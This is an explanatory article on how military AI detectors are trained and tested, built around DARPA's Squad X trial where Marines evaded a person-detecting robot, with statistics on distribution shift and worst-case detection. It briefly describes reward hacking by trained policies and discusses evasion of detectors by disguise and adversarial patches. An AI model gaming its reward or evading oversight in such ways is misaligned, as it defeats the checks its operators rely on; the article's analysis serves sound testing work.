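# Military AI against unpredictable people: what DARPA trials and similar tests show

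## How these systems learn and how armies test them

Military AI systems that do well in planned trials sometimes fail once the people facing them can act freely. In the best-known case, US Marines walked around in front of a robot for six days to train its software to detect people. On the seventh day, the robot detected none of the eight Marines who approached it.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The story is less absurd than it sounds, because six days of training teach a machine something much narrower than what a person is. How narrow depends on the pictures used in training.

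### Training, scores and thresholds

Developers teach a system to recognise people from examples rather than written rules. They collect thousands of images, and human labellers draw a box around every person in them. A neural network, which is a very large adjustable formula, turns the pixels of each image into its own boxes, each with a score for how strongly the contents resemble a person. A training program compares these boxes with the human ones, computes a penalty for every missed person and every false box, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this until the penalty stops falling. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and most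 of them have no plain meaning to an engineer.

The parameters encode whatever features accompanied the label "person" in the training images. If nearly everyone in them is upright and walking, the model may rely mostly on an upright, two-legged outline, and no penalty corrects this because the outline works on those images. Developers usually cannot tell beforehand which patterns the model will rely on most. Testers use the term "giraffing" for when a model reports giraffes that are not there because its training set had too many pictures with giraffes and too few without.

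Developers then check the network on images they held back from training. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers tests of AI-enabled systems, the data for tuning a model come from the same population as the training data, and the ordinary test data may come from it too. A high score on such data shows only that the network can handle new images of the kinds it was trained on. The manual's most important requirement is therefore an independent test set that the developers do not get and that contains both new and familiar kinds of examples.

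The system reports a person only when a score exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. In an invented example, a camera's software scores 1,000 patches of scenery in an hour, of which 20 contain a person and 980 contain bushes, posts and shadows.

| Threshold | People reported, out of 20 | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 60 | 23% |
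| 0.3 | 19 | 250 | 7% |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system reports, so it climbs here from 70% to 95%. The false alarm rate, which testers count per image or per hour, climbs with it. Lowering the threshold keeps every existing alarm and adds patches that scored a little lower. Some bushes score higher than some people, so the added patches include both. Engineers plot this trade-off as a "receiver operating characteristic" curve, with the detection rate on one axis and the false positive rate (the share of empty patches that set off an alarm) on the other. Choosing a point on the curve is a military judgement, because a missed intruder may get people killed, but a guard who gets 250 false alarms an hour will stop looking at them.

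Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. A detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 980 of the 1,000 patches correctly, or 98%. The Department of Defense gives the similar example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is almost always right but useless.

Lowering the threshold cannot fix every missed detection. If a person's outline is so unfamiliar that the network scores it at 0.02, the same as shrubbery, any threshold low enough to detect that person will also report most of the shrubbery. Fixing this requires different training data or a different sensor.

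Developers train a system that acts, such as a simulated fighter pilot, by reinforcement learning rather than from labelled examples, because nobody can label the correct movement of the stick for every fraction of a second. In a simulator, the program receives the positions and speeds of both aircraft, picks an action, and repeats this until one side wins or hits the ground. It then receives a reward or a penalty depending on the result, and the training algorithm makes the actions that tended to precede a reward more likely next time. Many fights later, the result is a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy learns from simulated opponents as a detector learns from labelled images, so it has practised only against the manoeuvres those opponents flew. It may also collect reward in a way its designers did not want, which engineers call reward hacking.

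### What changes between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, a detector trained on summer footage might be used in January, when coats are bulky, trees are bare and the light is low. The shift can occur even if no single image is unusual, because the overall mix of images has changed.

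An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that was absent or very rare in the training data, such as a man crossing a field inside a large rolling barrel. It can appear even when everything else in view matches the training footage.

A system is brittle if its performance falls sharply after a change in conditions that a competent person would handle. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 people walking past, but only 30 of the same 100 once they open umbrellas. That detector is brittle, because umbrellas would hardly trouble a human guard. A detector that dropped only from 95 to 90 after the same shift would not be brittle.

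The Department of Defense guidebook uses "brittleness" only in a narrower sense, to mean that very small changes in the input produce sharply different outputs. Testers may be unable to repeat such a failure because they cannot get exactly the same pixels from a camera twice. The wider sense is more useful for trials with people, where the changes (a crouch, a coat, a branch) are rarely tiny.

Brittleness in either sense undermines test engineers' usual method of testing at a few points and inferring what happens between them. This mostly works for an aircraft, because its behaviour changes smoothly over most of its range of speeds and heights, and engineers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense concedes on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that machine learning has no comparable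 underlying theory. A detector that works at 50 metres and at 100 metres will probably work at 75, but nobody can calculate a bound on the error from first principles, and the points where it performs badly may be scattered through the middle of the range instead of at its edges.

The changes described so far could all happen by accident. Snow falls, or a soldier mounts the camera on a mast instead of a vehicle, so the images show people from above. Such changes can ruin a detector's accuracy, but nobody chooses them to exploit its weaknesses. A developer can estimate how often it snows, collect snowy images, retrain the detector, and expect the improvement to last, because the weather does not adapt to the detector.

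An adaptive adversary watches how a system behaves and changes tactics to defeat it. He looks for the conditions in which the detector fails and then creates them, and after the developers fix one trick he tries another. The sensor image may be identical whether someone pulls up a hood to keep off the rain or to hide from the camera. But if hoods defeat the detector, adversaries will wear them much more often, so last week's footage cannot be used to predict how often the detector will meet hoods next week.

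The Department of Defense manual treats changing conditions and deliberate deception separately. Under the manual, the independent test set should include new kinds of example to cover changing operational and environmental conditions. Deliberate deception, which the manual calls "evasion", is covered in its requirements for testing survivability and lethality, alongside attacks such as poisoning training data. Scharre emphasized deliberate change in his remarks to Task & Purpose, saying that unusual cases will always exist but the military's real problem is an opponent who keeps changing.

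Average and worst-case performance also need different kinds of test. For average performance, testers can spread their trials over distances, light levels and weather according to a statistical plan. Such a plan can miss a weakness that lies between its chosen points, however many trials it contains. For the worst case, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends sequential red-teaming, in which a group acts as the adversary to find a system's weaknesses and uses the result of each attempt to plan the next, as a thinking enemy would.

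### DARPA, and who controls the enemy in a test

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds early and risky research for the US Department of Defense. The Eisenhower administration founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It runs no laboratories of its own, and its programme managers fund companies and universities, usually for a few years at a time. The armed services then decide whether to turn any of the results into equipment. Most DARPA trials are therefore demonstrations or experiments with prototypes, at a much earlier stage than the tests that inform a decision to buy.

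A demonstration tests whether a prototype can do what its makers developed it to do, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* page, a guide for Pentagon programme staff. The organisers normally control the opposing side, if there is one. They often hold a scripted trial, in which the people facing the system follow behaviour set in advance, such as walking from the gate to the wall, stopping and walking back. The word "demonstration" alone does not show how a system was tested, however. Some of the events on the university's list are only loosely scripted, and one lets developers choose between scripted and unscripted conditions. Certain fast-track programmes also have an "operational demonstration", which an independent test agency runs with representative units and missions.

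Developmental testing helps engineers check components and whole systems against technical specifications and the contract. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which advises the US Air Force, explains that in aviation this testing centres on the safety of flight. If a test needs an opposing side, engineers treat its behaviour as a test condition, like temperature. An engineer who wants the detection rate at 100 metres has people walk at that distance many times in the same way, and has good reason to forbid improvisation.

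US law (as published by GovInfo) defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Soldiers, not the system's designers, operate it against a realistic threat. The testers plan that threat and may give the soldiers who play it a lot of freedom or very little. The phrase "realistic combat conditions" does not specify how much, since a force can have authentic weapons and uniforms and still follow a route that someone else chose.

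In free play, the opposing people choose their own actions, within safety rules, and try to win. Armies know this best from exercises, whose main purpose is to train units. In an article for ALSA, a US centre for doctrine shared by the services, Vogt places exercises under the Army's operational mission and experiments under a separate institutional one, and warns of friction when both run at once. A commander who wants hard training for a battalion has no particular interest in whether a robot's software kept a clean log, so an event can easily give the opposing side freedom without producing good measurements.

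The requirements of a sound military experiment make tight control and free play hard to combine. *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*, a 2008 article by Richard Kass from the US Army's Operational Test Command, lists four: participants must be able to use the new equipment, experimenters must be able to detect a change in the results, they must be able to isolate its cause, and the results must carry over to real operations. Kass gives the example of a two-day exercise with old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second. If the operators find more targets on the second day, the new sensors may be better, or the operators may have learned on the first day where targets tend to be. Tight control helps rule out the second explanation. Free play brings the exercise closer to war, but it adds variation that makes a change in the score harder to detect and explain.

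Kass concludes that no single experiment can satisfy all four requirements, and he recommends a series of different ones. He is writing about experiments, which the Pentagon separates from acquisition tests, but the same difficulty arises in any trial where people can act freely. He sets priorities by the size of the effect. Experimenters should put control first when they expect a small effect and need to measure it precisely, and realism first when the effect is large but they are unsure whether it will appear with typical units in the field. By that rule, a few runs of free play are a good way to find out whether intruders can walk up to a sentry robot at will, but a bad way to tell whether new software has raised its detection rate from 90% to 93%.

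## The Squad X exercise: eight Marines against a robot that detects people

The Marines' game was a few runs of free play at the end of a week of collecting training data. It was part of Squad X, a DARPA effort to give infantry squads (units of about a dozen people on foot) the kind of sensors that usually only vehicles and aircraft carry. Most of what the public knows about the game comes from a short passage in Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), where Phil Root, the Army officer who ran the programme, describes what happened.

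### What DARPA was building

Squad X had two branches. The first, Squad X Core Technologies, developed components. DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015) lists the nine organisations hired for it, including Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and the software company Kitware. The second, Squad X Experimentation, combined those components with off-the-shelf equipment for troops to try, following the plan in DARPA's *Squad X Program Envisions Dismounted Infantry Squads of the Future* (2016). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists about $30 million for Squad X in 2017 and $37 million in 2018, which is modest by Pentagon standards.

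The people-detecting robot was part of a line of research called squad sensing. According to DARPA's programme page, *Squad X Core Technologies*, this research aimed to detect threats quickly enough for a squad on the move by combining several sensors and automating the detection. Root told Scharre that people were hard to detect because a walking person looks different from a standing one, and a person with a weapon looks different again, whereas a tank looks like a tank even when it is moving. The engineers therefore knew before the game that posture would matter.

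DARPA published two accounts of field tests with Marines at Twentynine Palms, a base in the Californian desert. The first, *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018), describes a week in which Marines used two rival systems. Lockheed Martin's system used autonomous robots to find enemy positions, so that the Marines could fire a precision grenade before the enemy noticed them moving. The other, from the defence contractor CACI, located and attacked radio and computer threats. Root said that by the end a squad could complete a mission that would normally take a platoon, which is several squads.

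The second account, DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), covers tests in early 2019. Squads moved through open desert and mock city blocks while ground and air robots scouted ahead and watched their flanks. The robots carried cameras, ground radar and electronic surveillance tools, some of them simulated. Staff Sergeant Andrew Hall, a Marine adviser to the programme, said the experiments let Marines see what the technology could do and, more specifically, what it couldn't.

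Neither DARPA account mentions the seventh-day game. We can infer little from the omission, because both accounts cover Squad X Experimentation, and DARPA later placed the game in Core Technologies. Although the accounts are good evidence of what DARPA was trying to build, they are poor evidence of how well the system found people, because neither gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, or describes how much freedom the people playing the enemy had.

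### The seventh day

After the six days of training, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and the Marines had to approach it. Any Marine who touched it without being detected would win.

Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. That would take each of them about 150 somersaults at two metres a roll, so Root may have rounded the distance up. Another two hid under a cardboard box, and Root said he could hear them giggling the whole time. His favourite was a Marine who stripped a fir tree and walked "like a fir tree" with little more than his smile visible, according to the excerpt in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

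Root said the robot detected none of the eight Marines. The somersaults, the box and the tree account for five of them, and the press reports do not describe how the other three approached. Root's quoted words also leave it unclear whether all eight touched the robot.

Neither DARPA nor the press has given a date for the exercise. Root joined DARPA in 2017, according to Federal Computer Week (2019), and he describes the game as something he started himself. DARPA calls it an early prototype test, and the agency planned to finish most of the component technologies by 2019. The exercise therefore most likely took place in 2017 or 2018, though it could have been slightly later. The location is also uncertain, but it was probably not Twentynine Palms, because one Marine stripped a fir tree and firs do not grow wild in the desert there.

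The public record also lacks several facts that an engineer would ask for first: the detection model, the company that built it, the score threshold, the number of false alarms that day, and which of the robot's sensors were on.

### How the story spread

Root told the story to Scharre, who put it in his book. In January 2023, before the book came out, Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, posted excerpts on Twitter, and technology sites began reporting the story from them. Fudzilla (2023) had published a version by 20 January. HotHardware's writer, working from the excerpt, described Root as an unknown source named "Phil".

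Two outlets did new reporting. Task & Purpose interviewed Scharre for an article that appeared on 24 January, and Business Insider obtained a statement from DARPA for *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). A spokesperson wrote that the experiment "appears to" be an early prototype test from Squad X Core Technologies, meant to help squads by detecting approaching people. The spokesperson had not read the book, so the statement supports the claim that the test happened but not the details about the box, the tree or the score.

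All these articles therefore rest on one witness's memory and a partial confirmation from his employer. Root is a fairly good witness, because he ran the programme, appears to have been there, and had little reason to invent a failure of his own project. But people tend to embellish this sort of story as they retell it, and nobody has published a log or a video to check it against.

Retellings of the story added mistakes. The Task & Purpose headline called the robot a "security camera". Slashdot's *US Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, which reprints an item from the photography site PetaPixel, said that the US Army was testing security cameras and that Marines stood behind trees. Root described one man carrying a tree, and a sensor meant to travel with a squad. A profile by WashU, the university where Scharre studied, shortened the somersaulting distance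 to 300 yards and said the sensor was learning to identify Marines, when its task was to identify people.

In the account closest to the event, the Marines trained the robot by walking about and tried to trick it only afterwards. According to Fudzilla, they trained it by trying to defeat it. If that were true, the robot would have failed against tricks like those it had practised on, which would be a much worse result.

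Business Insider reports that the Marines devised the game and placed the robot themselves, and Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* (2023) also treats the test as theirs. But Root told Scharre, "I wanted to see, game on, what would happen", so the idea was probably at least partly his. Futurism's *Marines evaded military robot hiding inside cardboard box* reports that the same eight Marines took part in both the training and the game, while Task & Purpose mentions only "a squad" for the training. If they were the same people, they had six days to watch the robot before they had to beat it, and could have learned what triggered it. That would make them adaptive adversaries rather than newcomers who guessed well.

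### Why the robot may have missed them

Scharre attributes the failure to distribution shift. The software had learned to detect people walking, and on the seventh day it had to detect people who were rolling, under a box or behind a tree. This explanation fits all three known tactics, but a little too easily, because almost any failure against new behaviour would count as distribution shift. Other explanations make more specific predictions and would require different repairs.

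One explanation is occlusion, which means that something blocked the camera's view of the person. If the box covered both Marines, the image contained no person to detect, and more pictures of people in odd postures would not have helped. The only visual clue was a cardboard box crossing a road. Occlusion also explains most of the fir tree case, but not the somersaults, since a man rolling across open ground is in plain view.

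Alternatively, the software may have searched first for a particular shape or kind of motion and ignored everything else. In *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, Stone reports Root's account that the programme's ground robots showed a Marine the motion they had detected, a still image and any weapon as evidence of a threat. If the software was searching for a walking motion, a somersaulting Marine with no visible weapon would have provided little such evidence. The engineers had also trained the system to prioritise doors and windows, so that it would find people as they came out. Marines crossing open ground towards a traffic circle may have come from neither. But Root did not say that the robot in the game worked this way, and the features he described to Stone may have come later.

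A filter for upright, walking movement explains the results much better than a filter for any movement. HotHardware describes the system as motion detection, but a simple motion detector should have reported the somersaults. A filter for walking would miss a rolling body, a sliding box, and perhaps a tree that hid its carrier's legs. In practice, this explanation is hard to tell apart from Scharre's, because a network trained only on walking people may well learn to detect only that kind of movement without anyone designing it to.

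The last possible explanation is a strict threshold. If the engineers had set it high to avoid false alarms, the robot might have given the Marines middling scores and reported none of them. But a slightly strict threshold would not be enough, because the robot had many chances to detect each Marine. Suppose a somersaulting Marine took five minutes to arrive and the robot had only a 1% chance of reporting him in any given second. If the seconds were independent, it would still have caught him about 95% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. They are not independent, since one second of video looks much like the next, and many systems report a target only after several detections in a row. Even so, the software must have been almost unable to detect Marines approaching this way, which suggests very low scores or a very high threshold.

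Distance would explain some of the misses early in a Marine's approach, but not a failure to detect him at arm's length. With a camera that has a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a standing man 300 metres away is about ten pixels tall, and a man curled into a ball is smaller still. At 30 metres, the standing man is nearly 100 pixels tall.

As a control, a ninth Marine could have walked up to the robot normally on the same day. If the robot had reported him, that would have ruled out a broken sensor or a threshold too high to detect even someone walking normally. Root, as quoted, does not mention such a control, and neither does DARPA. Without one, the game fails Kass's requirement that experimenters be able to isolate the cause of a result. If anyone kept the video, engineers could also run it through the same software at lower thresholds to see when it began to detect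 the Marines and how many bushes it mistook for people.

The robot probably missed the somersaulting Marines because its training data contained nothing like them, the Marines under the box because it hid them, and the Marine disguised as a tree for both reasons. Laboratory experiments on unusual poses and on occlusion make each explanation plausible, but they cannot show which one applied at the traffic circle.

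The choice of sensors could matter more than any of this. Cardboard blocks most of the heat radiation that an infrared camera picks up, but radar passes through it easily. A robot with working radar would have had a chance of tracking the two Marines under their box, even though only the box was visible to its camera. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised drone boats, shows how designers could use such a mismatch. Attackers with full knowledge of the camera software put printed patches on the hulls, which hid the boat from a small detector in 6 of 33 images and from a larger one in 8 of 35. A hidden boat still left a radar track, and the study assumes a defence that flags radar tracks with no matching camera detection. The robots at Twentynine Palms in 2019 had both cameras and ground radar. If the robot in the game also had both and still reported nothing, the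 failure was more serious than one caused only by a narrow set of training images.

### Would a human sentry have noticed?

Scharre writes that a human "would have easily seen through" these tricks. He is probably right about an alert sentry in daylight. Even a sentry who had never seen a cardboard box cross a road would know that boxes do not move or giggle by themselves. The sentry would only have to find the scene odd enough to go and look, even without recognising a Marine. A detector whose only category is "person" cannot report that something is odd.

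Still, nobody tested a human guard at the traffic circle. Root and the other onlookers knew that Marines were coming and roughly what they would try, so the disguises looked less convincing to them than they would have to someone who didn't know. Camouflage has long worked on human sentries, and a guard five hours into a night watch misses things that a fresh one would notice. The Marine disguised as a tree might have fooled a guard at the edge of a wood if he moved only when the guard looked away. A guard would be much less likely to miss two men somersaulting towards him across 300 metres of open ground.

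The comparison also depends on what the guard can see and hear. A sentry standing beside the robot could hear the giggling, but the robot may not have had a microphone. A fair trial would put people unaware of the game in front of the robot's own video feed, mix the Marines' approaches with long stretches of empty road, and count both the intruders they reported and their false alarms. The guards would probably do better than this prototype, but the margin is unknown, and "easily" is Scharre's judgement rather than a measurement.

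### What eight misses can establish

As a rough calculation, suppose the robot has a chance *p* of detecting a Marine on each approach. If the approaches are independent, the chance that it misses all eight is (1 − *p*)^8. For a robot that detects half of such Marines, this is 1 in 256, so the Marines almost certainly didn't just get lucky against a robot that usually detects people approaching this way.

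Statisticians usually turn such a result into an upper bound. They look for the detection rate at which eight misses in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^8 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

If the robot's detection rate were above about 31%, all eight Marines would go undetected less than one time in twenty, so about 31% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. If some Marines were easier to detect than others, the bound applies to their average chance of detection, because for a given average, unequal chances make eight misses less likely.

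The assumption that the attempts were independent matters more. Two Marines shared a box, so the robot would have detected both or neither, and the two who somersaulted may have approached together. If each pair counts as one attempt, there were six attempts, and the bound rises to about 39%. If a single fault, such as frozen software, caused every miss, the eight approaches amount to one observation.

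| How the attempts are counted | Independent attempts | 95% upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each Marine separately | 8 | 31% |
| Each pair as one attempt | 6 | 39% |
| All eight as one, because of a shared fault | 1 | 95% |

The last row also applies to any tactic that only one Marine tried. One man carried a fir tree and got through once. A robot that detected 90% of men carrying fir trees would still miss one in ten, so the game gives almost no information about that tactic on its own.

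The Marines needed only one of the eight to touch the robot undetected. If a robot independently detected each Marine 90% of the time, at least one would still get through in 57% of games (1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57). To have an even chance of stopping all eight, it would need to detect each Marine about 92% of the time. Even quite a good detector could therefore have lost, so the stronger evidence against this one is that all eight Marines reached it undetected.

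The 31% and the 39% are average chances of detection for the approaches the Marines used, and neither carries over to other tactics. The Marines chose those approaches because they hoped to win, not as a random sample of the ways a person might approach a robot. Both figures would be consistent with the robot detecting 99% of people who walked up to it normally, and they can't be used to estimate how well it would detect someone crawling along a ditch.

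The results carry over even less well to other systems. A different model, another threshold or a working radar could change all eight. There is also a selection effect, because an amusing failure is more likely to appear in a book than a trial in which the robot detects seven of eight Marines. Many other trials may have gone better without the public hearing about them.

The DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the team's detection ability "exceeded expectations" in the next experiment, which took place in a far more challenging environment. The spokesperson gave no figures and did not say whether the people in that experiment were free to cheat. The claim may well be true, since the team had watched the Marines win and would know what to fix. But if the people were following a script, a better score would not show that the team had fixed the weaknesses the Marines exploited.

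Scharre told Task & Purpose that AI was advancing rapidly and that the game's result did not indicate what the technology could do in 2023. The game is a good illustration of his broader point about opponents who keep changing, but a test of one prototype against eight Marines is weak evidence for it.

### The neural network that learned the weather

The Marines' story resembles a much older one about a machine that learned the wrong thing. In the usual version, the army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It does very well on the researchers' photographs but fails on new ones. Somebody then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the network has learned to tell sun from cloud.

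This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reaches that conclusion after searching for an original study. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* found a possible source in a well-known set of military images, but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992. The 1992 article, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, calls the episode a "legend". Commenters on another post, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, found no earlier reference and pointed to a 1998 web page warning that the story might be apocryphal.

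The tale may have begun as a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled, some fifty years later, that after a talk about a network that recognised tanks, he pointed out that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. If his memory is right, he raised a possible flaw that nobody confirmed, and later storytellers turned it into a discovery. Other versions replaced the weather with the time of day.

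The Marines' story is much better sourced than the one about the tanks. It comes from a named witness who ran the programme, and its sponsor is known and has said that a test of this kind took place. Nobody has found any such evidence for the tank story. Yet within two weeks of the first posts about the Marines, one version had changed DARPA to the Army and the robot to a security camera.

The two stories also describe different failures. In the tank story, the researchers accidentally collect photographs in which the weather matches the answer. A second batch, taken in mixed weather, would expose the mistake, and nobody would be trying to recreate it. The Marines chose what to do after the robot's training was over, so training it on more walking Marines, in any weather, would not have prepared it for the box.

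## What a test score can promise when the enemy chooses the conditions

A detector's test score is an average over the situations the testers included, weighted by how often they included each one. The Marines won by choosing situations that the engineers had left out. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely the conditions under which a score on one set of situations carries over to another, and an enemy can usually violate those conditions.

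### What links a test to use

Call the mix of situations in the test P and the mix in use Q. Let m(t) be the chance that the detector misses someone who approaches in manner t, such as walking or crouching. If P(t) and Q(t) are the shares of people who approach in that manner, the expected error under each mix is

R(P) = Σ P(t) · m(t)

R(Q) = Σ Q(t) · m(t)

Testers can estimate R(P) by counting misses, but a commander needs R(Q). Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from an identity that connects them:

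R(Q) = R(P) + [R(Q) − R(P)]

It is of little help because nobody can compute the bracket without knowing the right answers for data from Q. If Q consists entirely of one tactic that never occurred under P, the test score would be the same whether the detector always caught that tactic or always missed it. Rosenfeld and Garg conclude that bounding the error after a shift is impossible without assumptions.

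The simplest assumption is a limit on how much the test mix, P, differs from the mix in use, Q. The total variation distance, d, is the share of P that would have to change to turn it into Q. *MMLA* (2026), a preprint on machine-learning architectures, gives the standard result that R(P) and R(Q) differ by at most d times the largest possible loss. If a miss counts as a loss of 1, a test error of 2.9% and a distance of 0.1 mean an error of at most 12.9% in use. This calculation requires knowing d. If an enemy switches entirely to a new tactic, d is 1, and the bound no longer rules out the system missing him every time.

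Another assumption is that anything common in use appeared in training at least some fraction as often. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a guarantee under this assumption. If half of all intruders crouch but only 5% of the people in the training footage did, crouching was a tenth as common in training as in use, and a model that handled it badly would have shown a visible problem in training. For a tactic that never occurred in training, that fraction is zero and the guarantee does not apply. According to the paper, most of the cases people care about in practice are of this kind.

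Some guarantees cover new inputs, but they require the right answer for any given input to stay the same. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes this and also requires a limit on how far the inputs move and a certified limit on how sharply the model responds to such movement. An enemy can change the right answer for a given input. In a week of ordinary footage, a cardboard box has nobody in it, but on the Marines' seventh day a box in a similar picture hid two people. If the pictures are identical, no software that uses only the picture can be right both times. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that when no single classifier does well in both settings, training in one cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the other.

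Rosenfeld and Garg's own method uses unlabelled images from Q. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on test images and disagree with it as much as possible on those from Q. If the critic still disagrees little on the images from Q, the first classifier is probably still accurate. They assume that the first classifier would do no worse against the true labels than against the critic's. The resulting bound held in nearly all their benchmark tests, including some where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%, whereas earlier methods tended to overestimate accuracy most when the shift was largest.

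This is an advance for a hospital that has bought a new scanner. It helps less against an enemy, because the engineers need a sample of what he is doing, and he can change his behavior after they collect it.

Including attacks in the test doesn't solve the problem either. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies language models that grade other models' answers, allows the certified data to include deliberate attacks. But the certificate covers only one mix of inputs, including which attacks appear and how often, and a different mix requires a new calculation on a new labelled sample.

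### The average and the worst case

In an invented example, testers send 1,000 people towards a detector, 950 of them walking and 50 crouching. It detects 98% of the walkers and 80% of the crouchers, so its score is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.971

An enemy scout then finds that the detector reports someone crawling under a grey blanket only 5% of the time. From then on, his side crawls under grey blankets and is detected at that rate, though 0.971 is still a correct average for the people in the test.

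The testers could have included people under blankets and still not noticed the weakness from the score. If one person in 10,000 naturally approaches under a blanket, including blankets at that rate lowers the score by less than 0.0001. That weight is right for an average over ordinary traffic, but an enemy who knows that blankets defeat the system will use them every time.

The relevant figure against such an enemy is the lowest detection rate over T, the set of tactics open to him:

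worst case = min over t in T of [1 − m(t)]

The minimum depends mostly on which tactics belong in T. A tunnel defeats any camera, but it takes months to dig, so a patrol that must cross tonight cannot use one. A blanket costs almost nothing, so it belongs in T. The enemy also has to discover a tactic before he can use it, and may lose people while trying others. The minimum is therefore a worst case, and the detector will do better against a clumsy enemy.

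Large gaps between average and worst case appear even when nobody is attacking. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 98.1% on a standard collection of bird pictures, but 70.7% on the worst group of pictures. On a standard collection of celebrity portraits, the figures were 95.3% and 44.9%. A buyer also cannot use averages to choose between products. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares two fake news detectors with average accuracies of 91.58% and 91.63%. On their weakest subjects, they scored 86.96% and 89.66%, respectively.

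Developers can train directly for the worst case, but this lowers average accuracy. In the celebrity portraits, one method trained a second time with extra weight on the first attempt's mistakes. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 44.9% to 79.7% and lowered the average from 95.3% to 87.8%. That trade-off would be worth making for a sentry robot.

A more general method minimises the worst expected loss over every mix within a chosen distance of the training data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses the trade-off between the benefit of stronger robustness, which makes the model less sensitive to a shift, and its drawbacks. Someone also has to choose the distance, and the blanket may lie outside it. *MMLA* notes that optimising over a declared set of shifts guarantees nothing about shifts outside that set.

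### After the developers fix the blanket

In the invented example, the developers now film people crawling under blankets and retrain the detector, which raises its detection rate for people under blankets from 0.05 to 0.90. The enemy loses a few scouts, works out why, and switches to hiding them behind sheets of plywood.

| Manner of approach | Original detector | Retrained on blankets | Retrained on plywood as well |
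|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Crouching | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Crawling under a blanket | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Carrying plywood | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a loaded handcart | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Score on the original test | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| Rate the enemy faces | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The first round of retraining raised blanket detection by 0.85 but raised the detection rate the enemy faces by only 0.15, because he could switch to plywood, the next weakest point. The two rounds together still made the enemy's job a good deal harder. A manager who looked only at the original test would think the retraining had made the detector slightly worse.

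Real retraining can go better or worse than this. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues retrained image classifiers on pictures, half of them overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The improvement carried over to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to new colours. By analogy, training on a grey blanket might protect against a grey tarpaulin but not a red one. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) shows that training on one attack after another can reduce average robustness if the later training changes the model's parameters too much. Go programs retrained against known attacks have also lost to new ones.

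The enemy has an advantage simply because he moves second. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves a similar result for a different problem, in which an adversary adds bad samples to the training data. Some classes of distributions can be learned if he must choose the bad samples in advance, but not if he can see the clean data first.

Instead of retraining, the developers could lower the score threshold. Suppose this raises blanket detection from 0.05 to 0.40, and raises the false alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.1% per image. At 10 images a second, the camera takes 36,000 images an hour, so the guards would get 36 false alarms an hour. The rate would have to fall to 1 in 288,000 images to give them only one in an eight-hour watch. The software can ignore alarms that last for only one image, which helps with flickering shadows but not with a bush that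 looks like a person in every frame.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the retrained detector catches every intruder in a new trial. The calculation applied to the Marines' eight successes also gives an upper bound on the detector's true miss rate, *p*:

(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the rule works well for more than about 30 trials. After 300 approaches without a miss, testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below about 0.1%, they would need 3,000 approaches without a miss.

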